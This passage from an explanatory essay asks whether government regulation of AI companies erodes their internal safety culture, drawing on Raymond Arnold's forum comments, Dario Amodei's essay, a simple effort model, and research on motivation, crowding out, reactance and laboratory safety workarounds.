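# Does outside regulation of AI development weaken safety culture inside AI companies?

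## The claim that regulation can backfire on safety culture

Safety culture is the shared habits, beliefs and unwritten rules that shape how people in an organisation treat danger when nobody is checking. Governments also write formal safety rules for dangerous industries and send inspectors to enforce them, and people disagree about how these rules affect safety culture. A rule might teach people to be careful, or it might annoy them so much that they take no more care than it requires. The question now comes up in debates about AI companies, where some of the people most worried about advanced AI also worry that clumsy regulation would make these companies less careful.

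### Arnold's comment on biology laboratories

In March 2023, Raymond Arnold, who works for the organisation behind LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, expressed the worry that regulation can backfire on safety culture. He had published a post on the forum arguing that careful AI development is hard for organisational as well as technical reasons. His example was a plan he called "carefully bootstrapped alignment", in which a company uses its present AI systems to help make the next ones safe. Before each step up in capability, the company's decision-makers ask whether the new system is safe to run. The plan fails unless the company can stop when the answer is no.

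Arnold listed reasons why a company's safety precautions might fail. Employees who do not believe in the danger will try to get around them. Engineers who sat through overzealous testing in earlier jobs have reason to suspect that a new procedure is only for show. Researchers who dislike a pause can resign and do the same work elsewhere. He concluded that the problem was one of culture more than process, because staff have to accept the spirit of the precautions as well as the letter.

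He had come to the subject through research on organisations that run very dangerous operations with very few accidents. His earlier notes, *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, discuss a nuclear power plant, air traffic control and an aircraft carrier. He called the notes a shallow dive and pointed out that mistakes show up quickly in those settings, but much less so in AI research. In a later review of the notes, he wrote that he had spent a couple of months trying to understand why safety-minded staff at the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not put more weight on this kind of reliability, but that his efforts "petered out".

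Arnold discussed regulation in a comment he added under the March post, after talking to people who knew biology laboratories. He reported that some lab rules are stricter than the danger warrants, such as a full fifteen minutes of handwashing after a spill, and that staff see them as the institution's way of protecting itself. He would like AI development to go more slowly everywhere, so he could see the appeal of simply adding more restrictions. He made three distinct claims about that idea.

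One argument is that blanket restrictions can only come from outside, as regulation, and cannot build a safety culture inside a company. People trying to build that culture need a correct protocol so that their colleagues don't learn to ignore it. This leaves open whether a government could use such restrictions to slow the whole industry.

He also claims that rules that make no sense will produce "more backlash and immune response", even when they come from outside the company. This is his only claim about backfiring.

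He also thought that even the best regulation he could imagine, run by real bureaucracies, would fall short of what safe development needs. In his view, a company building AI that matches people across most intellectual work would have to be significantly better than those rules would make it. Someone could hold this view and still believe that regulation does a lot of good.

Arnold predicted backlash against senseless rules, not against regulation as such, and he did not estimate how large the backlash would be or how much less careful people would become. A case against regulating AI based on his comment would also have to assume that the rules will be senseless and show that the hostility does damage.

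Another reader of the same post argued nearly the reverse, that penalties and public embarrassment push companies into building careful habits and that probably nothing else does. The reader predicted that most companies with highly developed risk management would turn out to be subject to government regulation. Neither writer offered systematic evidence.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a warning much like Arnold's in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the attitude that "no action is too extreme" when humanity's fate is at stake "simply leads to backlash". He was thinking partly of 2023 and 2024, when in his view some of the least sensible people worried about AI called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and the subject became polarised and then gridlocked. Closer to Arnold's point, he also wrote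 that overly prescriptive laws could force companies to run tests that waste time and make nobody safer, and that this "safety theater" would cause backlash too.

Amodei runs Anthropic, which such laws would bind, so his preference for light rules calls for some caution, though the same essay supports some binding law. His most interesting evidence comes from Anthropic's own safety framework, a published plan for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. Amodei reports in a footnote that the company has "over and over again" made the framework too rigid, drawing lines that seemed important beforehand but silly in retrospect. If a company with every reason to get its own rules right still does this, the problem is how little anyone knows about a fast-moving hazard, and a rule can stop making sense no matter who wrote it.

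The general complaint is much older than AI regulation. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan's *Going by the Book* (1982) examined the problem of "regulatory unreasonableness", and *The Politics of "Regulatory Unreasonableness"* (1983) reviewed the book in a full essay.

### Safety culture, red tape and backlash

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. IAEA (1998), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, traces it to an advisory group's 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The same group published a report devoted to safety culture in 1991. In the foreword to IAEA (2002), the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, wrote that formal systems for controlling risk are essential, and that winning the workforce's commitment to safety is equally important.

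Safety culture still has no internationally agreed definition, according to the OECD study *Fostering a safety culture in the energy sector*. Researchers mostly measure it by asking employees what they think of their employer's attitude to safety. The study cites an analysis of fifteen major petrochemical accidents between 1980 and 2010, which found that poor safety culture contributed to twelve. This is suggestive, but because the analysis covered only accidents, it cannot show how many firms with equally poor safety cultures had none.

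Safety culture surveys are hard to interpret because workers in a strong safety culture feel free to criticise their managers, and that criticism lowers the score. OECD researchers surveyed about a thousand people at energy regulators and energy companies in four countries and found that managers rated safety culture higher than frontline staff did, though by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale. They think an organisation's scores are better compared with its own earlier scores than with those of other organisations. Showing that a regulation eroded safety culture therefore requires a measurement from before the regulation was introduced. The researchers also repeat a common conclusion of accident inquiries, that regulators have an important role in promoting safety culture but cannot create it on their own.

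Red tape here means rules that take effort to follow but do not serve their intended purpose. The definition comes from the public administration scholar Barry Bozeman, whose 1993 article is the starting point of the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Red Tape Literature in Public Administration* (2022). Bozeman distinguished "rules born bad", which never had a legitimate purpose, from "good rules gone bad", which had one and lost it. In AI, it seems that rules with a legitimate purpose could lose it quickly.

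Other scholars define red tape by what managers think of a rule, whether or not the rule works. By this definition, a useful precaution can count as red tape if managers have never heard the reason for it, and a useless rule may not count if it seems sensible to them. The same review reports Leisha DeHart-Davis's finding that how people see a rule affects how much they cooperate with it.

Explaining a rule well may not be enough to prevent resentment. According to LSE (2024), an article from the London School of Economics on the psychology of red tape, government rules reflect who won and who lost a political dispute, and the losers feel threatened by those rules and react with anger or frustration. If that is right, even a sensible AI law will meet some hostility if it is hotly contested. The article adds that monitoring and enforcement costs rise drastically when people do not comply voluntarily.

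Backlash is a hostile response to a rule. Staff can ignore the rule, a firm can comply on paper without changing how anybody works, and an industry can fight the rule politically. Arnold and Amodei both warn of backlash, but Arnold's example was about laboratory staff, while Amodei was mostly writing about politics. Their warnings therefore support each other less than they seem to, since a company may lobby hard against a law while its engineers work as carefully as before.

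### Kinds of rule

Whether staff see the sense in a rule depends partly on the kind of rule. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) explains how a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine sorted safety rules into four kinds. The committee classified rules by whether they set the means a firm must use or the end it must reach, and by whether they target one contributor to the risk or the risk as a whole.

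| Kind of rule | What the regulator fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | The exact action to take against one hazard | Wash hands for fifteen minutes after a spill |
| Performance-based rule | A result to reach on one hazard, by any method | Keep a factory's emissions below a limit |
| Management-based regulation | A planning process aimed at the whole risk | Analyse threats, run a safety programme, revise it regularly |
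| General duty | The overall outcome, by any method | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

The last two examples come from a presentation by Cary Coglianese, a law professor who sat on the committee. People often use the labels loosely. For instance, some call management-based regulation "performance-based", even though firms do not have to demonstrate any result, which would be hard to do anyway when the aim is to prevent disasters that almost never happen. Management-based regulation requires a firm to write and follow its own safety plan, which the regulator then checks. The committee thought this could work well for complex risks that vary by site, if the regulator has the skill to audit the plans and the firms have the capacity to write good ones.

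The case against prescriptive rules for AI is fairly strong. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that regulators can't specify the right actions in advance, because AI systems vary too much and change too quickly, and regulators know less about them than developers do. One of their examples is a ban on using race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate from zip codes that correlate with race, and the ban can backfire if it keeps developers from finding and correcting the problem. They recommend management-based regulation instead.

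*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) looks specifically at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It argues that specific rules give these companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date and can lead to a "box-ticking attitude". Its example of a specific rule is a requirement to fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Such a law would tie every company to one technique even after better ones appeared. The paper recommends starting mostly with broad principles and close oversight, building up the regulator's expertise, and making the rules more specific over time. It adds that people who reject its assumptions, for instance that the risks are still poorly understood, might reasonably prefer more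 detailed rules from the start.

Both arguments are based on the nature of the technology, not on measurements of how staff at an AI company reacted to a rule. They suggest that Arnold's worry should apply most to prescriptive rules written by outsiders who only partly understand the technology. Management-based regulation is closer to what he wanted, since the people doing the work can devise a protocol they believe in, but it also makes it easy for an unwilling firm to comply only on paper.

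### A test for whether a rule backfires

Damage to safety culture and damage to safety are different things, and a little arithmetic helps to keep them apart. Suppose the staff of an AI company do some safety work each week that nobody makes them do. They chase an odd test result, or hold up a launch for a day to check something. Let *c* be the hours they spend this way. A new law then compels *m* hours of additional safety work. Let *q* be the value of a compelled hour, counting a voluntary hour as worth one. Total safety is then

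S = q·m + c

Suppose that before the law, staff put in 40 voluntary hours (c = 40) and no compelled hours (m = 0), so total safety effort S is 40. The law compels 10 hours, each worth half a voluntary hour (q = 0.5), which adds 5. If staff resent the law and their voluntary effort drops to 36, S is 41, so the company is safer even though its culture is weaker. If voluntary effort drops to 34, S is 39 and the law has backfired. A rule backfires when voluntary effort falls by more than q·m, which is 5 hours in this example. The senselessness of the rule matters so much to Arnold's claim because when the compelled work is worthless, q is 0 and any fall in voluntary effort is a loss.

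The idea behind this sum comes from economics. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012), a survey of fifty experiments, splits the effect of an incentive into a direct part, which works through costs and benefits, and an indirect part, which works through people's other motives, such as a wish to help or a sense of duty. An incentive crowds out voluntary effort when the indirect part is negative, which makes the two substitutes, and crowds it in when the indirect part is positive, which makes them complements. The survey found that incentives often do have an indirect effect, contrary to the usual assumption in economics, and that crowding out is more common than crowding in. In the example, having no indirect effect would mean that c stays at 40 whatever the law demands.

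Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also point out that people may react to the size of an incentive or to its mere presence, which affects how heavy a rule should be. In the earlier example of a fall from 40 to 36, if staff withdraw 0.4 of a voluntary hour for each compelled hour, a rule that adds 0.5 to S per compelled hour raises S at any size. But if introducing the rule removes 4 voluntary hours whatever its size, it has to compel more than 8 hours to raise S, and a lighter rule of 6 hours leaves S at 39. Amodei's advice to impose the least burden that will do the job makes good sense if people react to size, but if they react to presence, a token rule could be the worst choice.

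It does seem that a new restriction can lose more goodwill than it gains in compliance. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days a year. The number of firefighters calling in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day rose tenfold over the previous year. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and the next year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes class the case as anecdotal, and the bonus dispute makes it hard to say how much of the later rise was a reaction to the limit itself. The case also concerns pay and attendance, so it is not direct evidence about safety culture.

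The sum shows that a rule can do harm without causing resentment. Staff have limited working hours, so if all 10 compelled hours come out of the 40 they used to give voluntarily, S drops to 35 even if everyone supports the law. A rule can also have a negative q, as the ban on racial variables would if it kept developers from finding discrimination. Critics of regulation can fairly point to both problems, but explaining the rule's purpose better would not fix either one.

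Each level of backlash affects a different variable in the sum. Hostile staff lower c. A firm that complies only on paper pushes q towards zero, because its staff still spend hours on compliance without any benefit. An industry that wins its political fight reduces m or keeps it at zero.

A company's accounts don't show these quantities, and the formula oversimplifies in at least one important way by treating q as fixed. People who care about danger will probably fill in a compulsory risk assessment honestly, while people who have stopped caring may copy out last year's. In that case, a fall in c would also lower q, and the loss would be larger than the example suggests.

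Backlash among staff makes an AI company less safe only if four things happen in turn. Staff have to see no purpose in a rule, either because it has none or because nobody has explained it. They have to resent the rule rather than simply comply. Their resentment has to spread to useful precautions, so that a researcher who is fed up with a pointless form also becomes slower to report a worrying test result. Finally, the lost effort has to reduce safety more than the rule improves it. Arnold's conversations about laboratories give some evidence that people see no purpose in certain rules and find them irritating. He feared that they would learn to ignore a whole protocol as a result, but he described no one who skipped the fifteen-minute wash and then grew careless with the samples.

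## How people respond to rules they are given no reason for

People who see no point in a rule might resent it, or they might follow it without minding. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied what makes the difference, mostly with students, and economists have run experiments on fines and minimum requirements. Giving people a reason seems to help, but the effect is modest and depends a lot on who gives the reason and how.

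### How a rule becomes one's own

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, in the 1970s. It started with intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is enjoyable. Gagné and Deci (2005) acknowledge in *Self-determination theory and work motivation* that a simple contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation made the theory hard to apply to workplaces. Much useful work is dull, so people rarely do it for enjoyment. The theory therefore grew to cover internalisation, which means coming to accept a rule's purpose as one's own and so following the rule even when nobody is watching.

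*Fostering Personal Meaning and Self-relevance* (Vansteenkiste, Aelterman and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes four motives for doing something that isn't enjoyable in itself, according to how far the person has accepted the reason for it. The paper is about schools, but the four motives also apply to an engineer whose company requires a written report on every odd result in a safety test.

| Motive | Why the engineer writes the report | What tends to follow |
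|---|---|---|
| External | To avoid a reprimand | The effort fades once the checking stops |
| Introjected | She would feel guilty if she didn't | Real effort at first, with anxiety and a higher risk of giving up later |
| Identified | She thinks the reports catch problems that matter to her | Persistence and better performance |
| Integrated | Careful reporting fits her other values and the kind of engineer she wants to be | Much the same, and studies struggle to separate the two |

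Safety culture concerns what people do when nobody is checking, so it depends mostly on the last two motives.

According to the theory, people accept a rule in this fuller way only if they see why it is useful for something they care about. They must also feel able to follow it, connected to the person who introduced it, and that they are acting willingly. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, treat competence, relatedness and autonomy as innate psychological needs. An engineer who likes her manager and finds the reports easy, but feels that she has no say, may write them only to please him or to avoid guilt. If the rule frustrates her needs badly enough, she may break it on purpose.

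Autonomy in this sense is compatible with rules. In their review of classroom research, Patzak and Zhang (2025) treat structure and support for autonomy as things a teacher has to blend. But rules usually come in a controlling form. Donald and Bradshaw (2021) describe a controlling setting as one that pushes people towards particular outcomes with outside rewards or penalties, with words like "must" and "should", or by taking away choices, and almost every statute fits that description. Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues (2022), in *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True*, argue that even a constraining rule can feel less controlling if its makers give a reason, offer some choice, or show that they understand how people feel about it.

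Vansteenkiste and colleagues know of no evidence that behaviour under pressure turns by itself into a willing habit once the pressure ends, though many teachers believe that pupils who are pressured at first will come to value the work later. If companies worked like pupils, this would count against a forum reader's claim to Arnold that penalties and embarrassment push companies into careful habits. But unlike a pupil, a company facing penalties can hire people who already care about safety and put them in charge.

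### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed a different explanation of resistance in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). He argued that when people believe they have a particular freedom and someone threatens or removes it, they feel an urge to get it back, which he called reactance. The urge is stronger when the freedom matters more to them and when the threat is greater. They may do the forbidden thing, want it more than before, or turn hostile towards whoever took it away.

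In the early 1970s, the Miami area banned phosphate detergents for a publicly known reason, to reduce water pollution. The marketing researcher Michael Mazis compared shoppers there with shoppers in Tampa, which had no ban. He reported in 1975 that Miami shoppers rated phosphate detergents as more effective than Tampa shoppers did.

The two theories overlap, since Vansteenkiste and colleagues expect reactance when a rule frustrates people's needs. But the theories lead to different advice. If self-determination theory is right, a good explanation from someone who respects the staff should remove much of the resistance. Reactance theory predicts some resistance even to a rule that people understand, because they have still lost a freedom. It also predicts that resistance depends on what people were used to. A researcher who could once start a large training run whenever she liked may resent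 having to get approval, while a colleague who joined later never had that freedom. A survey of staff in the month after a new AI law took effect could therefore overstate how much resentment will last.

### A dull task, with and without a reason

*Facilitating Internalization* (Deci, Eghrari and colleagues, 1994) reports the classic experiment on giving people reasons. The researchers asked university students to do a boring task, pressing a key whenever a dot of light appeared on a screen. They varied whether the experimenter explained why the task was useful, whether he or she acknowledged that it could be dull, and whether the instructions conveyed choice or gave orders. Afterwards the students had free time in which they could carry on with the task or stop.

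The more of these three elements the instructions contained, the more choice the students felt, the more they valued the task, and the more they persisted with it in their free time. A minority of the students who had heard little or none of this also carried on, but their persistence was not linked to whether they liked or valued the task. Vansteenkiste and colleagues think these students had introjected the reason, so they kept going out of something like guilt. This matters to anyone inspecting a company, because two engineers can file the same reports this year from different motives, and only one of them may still be doing so carefully in three years.

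The experiment mainly tested how the three elements add up, so it gives less information about what a reason does alone. Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Hyungshim Jang that isolated this effect. Before a statistics class, some students heard a reason for learning the material and others did not. Engagement declined during the class among students who heard no reason, while the reason protected the others against the decline. In a survey of high-school students by Erika Patall and others, pupils whose teachers gave more reasons valued their coursework more, but giving reasons was not linked to feeling freer once the researchers accounted for the teachers' other habits. A reason may help people see the value of a rule without making it feel less like an order.

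The best summary of this research is a 2017 meta-analysis by Rebecca Steingut, Erika Patall and Shannon Trimble, which pooled the results of 23 experiments that compared giving people a reason with giving them none. Vansteenkiste and colleagues report its results as follows.

| Outcome | Effect of giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Feeling of autonomy | Medium increase |
| Value placed on the task | Medium increase |
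| Engagement | Small increase |
| Performance | Small increase |
| Feeling of connection to others | None found |
| Autonomous and controlled motivation | None found |
| Feeling of competence | Decrease |

By a common convention, an effect of about half a standard deviation is medium and one of about a fifth is small. If giving a reason had an effect of exactly a fifth of a standard deviation, the average person who heard one would perform better than about 58% of the people who did not, compared with 50% if there were no effect. With an effect of half a standard deviation, the figure would be about 69%. Explaining a rule seems to change what people think of it more than what they do.

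Few of the experiments measured competence, so the decrease may not be real. If it is, it may be because hearing how much a task matters makes people doubt they can do it well. That would be awkward for AI companies, because the honest reason for many of their safety tests is that a mistake could be catastrophic.

Some reasons work better than others. Steingut's team found that reasons did more to make people value a task and engage with it when the task was dull, which is encouraging for compliance work, since much of it is dull. Reasons also did more for engagement when the speaker acknowledged that people might dislike the task. Vague reasons do worse. In one experiment, pupils in a physical education class who were told that a new exercise was important for their future felt more internal pressure to try hard but didn't come to value the exercise for themselves. Telling engineers that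 "safety is our top priority" may well have a similar effect.

Adding a second reason can also weaken the first. In another experiment, students read a text about recycling after hearing that it would help the community, save them money, or both. Those who heard both reasons were less involved and performed worse than those who heard only about the community. An AI company that tells its staff a test protects the public may weaken that argument by adding that the test also keeps the company out of court.

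Vansteenkiste and colleagues also warn against justifying a lesson by saying that the curriculum is imposed on the teacher too. This reason means something to the teacher, but pupils are unlikely to find it meaningful and may feel more controlled. Companies are likely to use the same kind of reason, as when a manager says that the lawyers insist on a rule.

Other studies have found less benefit from reasons and respectful language. *An experimental investigation into whether choice architecture interventions are considered ethical* tested interventions that steer choices without banning anything. Changing the stated reason for an intervention did not affect how much people thought it threatened their autonomy, although it had in the pilot study. *Autonomy-supportive instructional language does not enhance skill acquisition* (St. Germain, McKay and colleagues, 2025) found no advantage for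 polite, choice-giving instructions over controlling ones when people learned a physical skill. *The combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs* (McKay, Bacelar and colleagues, 2023) concluded that small studies and selective reporting had greatly exaggerated the benefits of letting learners control their own practice. Learning a movement is very different from obeying a safety rule, but the research on giving reasons also relies on small experiments, so the true effects could be smaller than the published ones.

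### Fines and minimum requirements

The best-known evidence that a penalty can backfire comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks. Parents sometimes came late to collect their children, and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, roughly three dollars, for parents more than ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, the number of late parents at those centres rose and settled at about twice the earlier level. There was no such rise at the other four centres. Lateness stayed high after the six centres dropped the fine.

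As the paper's title suggests, parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service. Late parents had been imposing on the teacher, but once there was a fine they could feel that they had paid for the extra time. This is crowding out without any sign of resentment, so a kinder explanation of the fine might not have prevented it. The fine was also very small, and the study did not test a painful one. The result is therefore a better warning about token fines than about fines on factories, which can be large enough to hurt.

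Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe four ways in which an incentive can change people's other motives. It can reveal something about the person who imposed it, for instance that she thinks her staff are lazy. It can change what kind of situation people think they are in, as it probably did in Haifa. It can offend their sense of autonomy, which is close to Brehm's idea. Over time, it can change what they learn to care about. A good explanation might help with the first and third, but it's less clear that it would help with the others.

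Bowles contrasts the Haifa fine with the fifteen-cent tax on plastic shopping bags that Ireland introduced in 2002. Bag use fell by more than 90%. A publicity campaign had prepared the public for the Irish tax, whereas the day-care centres simply announced their fine. He thinks the campaign helped shoppers to see the tax as a message about littering, so that the financial and moral reasons to avoid plastic bags reinforced each other. This is a plausible case of crowding in, but the comparison is loose because it is easier for a shopper to bring a bag than for a parent to leave work.

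A minimum requirement is closer to what a safety regulator imposes. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested one in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), an experiment with pairs of Swiss students. One student, the agent, had 120 points and chose how many to give up. Her partner, the principal, received two points for each one she gave up. Before she chose, the principal could set a minimum or leave the amount up to her.

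When the principal could impose a minimum of 10 points, agents gave an average of 23 if he chose not to and 17.5 if he did. A minimum of 5 cut the average by more, about half. A minimum of 20 made little difference overall, because it forced selfish agents to give enough to make up for what generous ones held back. Many of the agents who gave less under control said they had felt distrusted. These results are consistent with people reacting more to the presence of a rule than to its size.

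Later experiments have made this look less alarming. In *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the study four times with 476 people. They again found that some agents gave less when the principal controlled them, so *c* in the earlier sum fell, but this loss was usually smaller than the gain from forcing selfish agents to give something.

It also matters who imposes the minimum. In another version of Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, the experimenters fixed it at 10, and agents gave more than they did when the principal had chosen the same minimum himself. In *Legitimacy of Control* (2011), Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found that control did less harm to motivation when it did not single out a particular agent. Both results suggest that a rule might cause less offence in a statute than as a company's own policy. A law that applies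 to every frontier developer doesn't single out the staff of any one company, and a manager who enforces it isn't showing that she distrusts her team. But researchers may still take offence if they think legislators regard them as reckless.

### Penalties and the quality of work

Psychologists have long argued about whether rewards reduce people's interest in a task. Ryan and colleagues report that in a 1999 meta-analysis by Deci and others, tangible rewards reduced how much people chose to do the task later (a correlation of -0.17). Praise increased it (0.16), and unexpected rewards had no effect. Ryan and colleagues count correlations of about 0.1 as small and 0.2 as medium.

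Three years earlier, two critics had called the damage from rewards a myth. Deci's team reexamined the critics' data and found omitted results, misclassified conditions and copying errors. The critics did not dispute these findings, but they still rejected the theory. Ryan and Deci founded that theory, so their account of the argument may be biased.

For safety, it matters more whether people do the work well than whether they enjoy it. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined 183 sets of results from schools, workplaces and sport, covering more than 212,000 people. It found that people with more intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not they also had an incentive. When it used both to predict performance, incentives better predicted how much people did, while intrinsic motivation was a far better predictor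 of how well they did it.

| Kind of performance | Weight of intrinsic motivation | Weight of incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Quantity | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Ryan and colleagues report standardised weights, so the two columns are comparable. Intrinsic motivation also had a weaker link to performance when the incentive depended directly on results (0.21) than when the connection was looser (0.34). Cerasoli and colleagues describe this as a kind of crowding out, but they conclude that incentives and intrinsic motivation "are not necessarily antagonistic" and that researchers should study them together.

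This suggests that in an AI company, penalties can produce more safety reports but can't do much to improve their quality. An inspector can count completed tests, but it is much harder to penalise an engineer for failing to wonder why a model behaved strangely in one of them. However, the figures are mostly about rewards, and they show that motivated people perform better without showing that motivation is the cause. Cerasoli and colleagues acknowledge that doing well at something probably also makes people enjoy it more.

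### From the regulator to the laboratory

Most of this evidence concerns individuals who did a small task for a researcher or a teacher. A regulator, by contrast, addresses a company, whose lawyers read the law and whose managers turn it into a procedure. The engineers may never see the law or the reasons for it, even if the legislature explained them well. Conversely, a good manager can find a convincing reason for a rule that came without one.

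Workplace studies suggest that managers play an important part in this. A 2018 meta-analysis of 72 studies, reported by Ryan and colleagues, found that employees whose managers supported their autonomy were more likely to value their work (a correlation of 0.26) and to enjoy it (0.34). Slemp, Field and Ryan (2024) pooled 881 samples with more than 440,000 people and found that support for people's psychological needs had a strong link to well-being but only a small to moderate one to performance. These are correlations, and people who already love their jobs may rate their managers more kindly.

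A study of a Canadian telecommunications company comes closer to the situation of a firm facing a new law. Marylène Gagné and her colleagues asked employees about a coming reorganisation, and again 13 months later, when it was under way. Employees who felt at the start that the company had explained the change and respected their point of view were more willing to accept it later. However, the company had chosen to reorganise, and employees who accept a change may not carry it out carefully.

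A reason is also only one part of a good rule. The public administration scholar Leisha DeHart-Davis interviewed employees of American city governments about the rules they worked under. In *Green Tape* (2009), she concluded that effective rules have five features:

- The rule is in writing.
- What it requires really does serve its purpose.
- It is no stricter or looser than that purpose needs.
- Managers apply it consistently.
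- The people it affects understand what it is for.

Arnold's handwashing rule shows why the last feature can't make up for the others. The staff already saw the rule as the institution's way of protecting itself. When nobody explains a rule, people are likely to come up with their own explanation, which may be unflattering. A better explanation could correct the staff if they were wrong. But if the danger calls for less washing than the rule requires, an honest explanation would only confirm their suspicion.

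Explaining rules well is therefore worth doing and takes a regulator little effort, but the experiments give no grounds for expecting an explanation to make up for a bad rule. They also provide little evidence about the step that matters most to Arnold's argument, because none of the researchers gave people a pointless rule and then observed how they treated a sensible one. The students in Deci's experiment faced only one dull task, and the Haifa parents faced only one fine.

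Asking people to work out for themselves why a task matters may be better than telling them. Vansteenkiste and colleagues suggest this approach, with some guidance so that people don't get stuck. In one set of experiments, students with little confidence in mathematics benefited most when they produced their own reasons and also heard some from the researchers. Management-based regulation could do something similar, since writing a safety plan gives staff a chance to think about what each precaution is for. This only works if the engineers help write the plan, because they will see a plan written by the legal department alone as just another order.

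## Workarounds and paper compliance

Staff who think a rule is pointless may quietly stop following it, and a firm may produce the documents a rule requires without changing how anyone works. Researchers have studied workarounds in laboratories and on building sites, and paper compliance in shipping, nursing homes and corporate privacy offices. Much of their evidence suggests that firms write many of the pointless rules themselves.

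### Skipped precautions in laboratories

Arnold thought the fifteen-minute handwash annoyed laboratory staff because they knew fairly well how dangerous their samples were. He wrote that if AI were only about as dangerous as biology, he might separate the rules that definitely matter from the self-protective ones.

Another reader of his post told a different story. The reader's wife had worked with the virus that causes COVID-19 in a laboratory at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four containment levels. Her colleagues had advanced degrees and had to complete about a month of safety training and pass an exam before they could enter. They wore pressurised suits, but when a suit indicated that its filter or battery needed replacing, they decided it could wait. They also put off replacing the ultraviolet lamps, and they regularly stayed all night without proper sleep to finish experiments.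 The reader thought they had become overconfident because nothing bad had happened so far.

This second explanation is habituation, where people grow less careful about a danger as they get used to it. Both stories are second-hand, but the difference matters because the explanations call for opposite remedies. A laboratory should cut excessive rules if they are making people careless, but if habituation is the cause, cutting them removes protection without restoring caution. We would expect staff who resent senseless rules to skip only those, and habituated staff to neglect sensible precautions too. Changing the filter on a suit that keeps out a dangerous virus is a sensible precaution, so the reply fits habituation better.

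Personal experience is a poor guide to whether a rule is useless or guards against something rare. Suppose skipping a precaution leads to an infection once in 10,000 times. A researcher who skips it once every working day, about 250 times a year, has a 97.5% chance of getting through the year unharmed. If 200 people at her institute do the same, they should expect five infections a year between them.

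Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev demonstrated the effect in a 2004 experiment. In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Nearly two-thirds of the students who read these odds accepted the small certain loss, the choice most like taking a precaution. Other students had to learn the odds by pressing buttons and watching what happened, and fewer than a third of them accepted the certain loss. Annoyance at a senseless rule could not have caused this, because the experiment had no such rule. Many of these students had seen the bad outcome rarely or never before they chose.

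Over-strict rules might still speed up habituation, because people who break them almost never come to harm. Someone who washes for five minutes instead of fifteen and stays healthy may correctly conclude that the rule was too strict, then wrongly assume the same about the next one.

Surveys of scientists offer some evidence for both explanations. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, first published in *Nature* in January 2013, reports on a survey of about 2,400 scientists from many fields. About 86% thought their laboratories were safe places to work, although just under half had been injured. They named "time and hassle" and "apathy" as the biggest barriers to better safety, followed closely by a focus on compliance over safety, weak leadership and a poor understanding of the requirements. One scientist complained that training aimed at "blind compliance to avoid liability"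 and didn't explain the reason for each measure. Arnold had heard much the same. But two-thirds thought inspections improved safety, and only about a fifth said safety rules had made them less productive. The sample was not random, because the organisers emailed people registered on *Nature*'s website and asked research leaders to pass the survey on.

Accident investigators have blamed familiarity more directly. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* quotes the University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety, which investigated one university accident and wrote that perceived familiarity can shift researchers "from cautiousness to complacency". The people involved in that accident had underestimated or misunderstood the risk and wore no protective equipment. The laboratory had no standard operating procedure for the work, so they were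 not reacting to an over-strict one. The same paper cites a comparison of more than 1,200 researchers in universities, government and industry, in which those who thought their experiments carried little risk were less likely to wear protection. Bechtold (2018), in *What Affects Researchers’ Risk Perception in Academic Labs?*, reports the centre's finding that more than half of researchers in academic laboratories underestimate their risk, though some of the researchers in the comparison may have judged theirs correctly.

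A more recent survey points to a third explanation, career pressure. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) asked life scientists at a leading American university how often a typical scientist in their field should think about the risks of the work, and how often they did so themselves. Of the 19 students, postdocs and staff who answered about laboratory accidents, 15 fell short of their own standard. They did not seem to find safety very burdensome, rating the burden of dealing with accident risks at about 2.5 on average on a five-point scale, though one participant worried that science could get lost in "mazes of senseless bureaucracy". Most participants thought that career pressures discourage scientists from considering risks, and only seven thought that these pressures encourage it. The survey had 127 usable responses, mostly from people in low-risk laboratories, so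 these figures are only a rough guide.

Most incident records don't show why people departed from a procedure. El Jaouhari, Atchessi and colleagues (2022), in *Multivariate analyses of risk factors associated with laboratory exposure incidents*, analysed 284 Canadian incidents that exposed 614 people to pathogens or toxins. Problems with standard operating procedures made up 26% of the root causes and "human interaction" 19%. The procedure category combines people who ignored a procedure with laboratories that had none, and human interaction combines cutting corners with honest slips. The researchers found no link between incidents and years of experience. This isn't good evidence against habituation, because they knew only the median experience of the people exposed each month and nothing about colleagues who avoided exposure.

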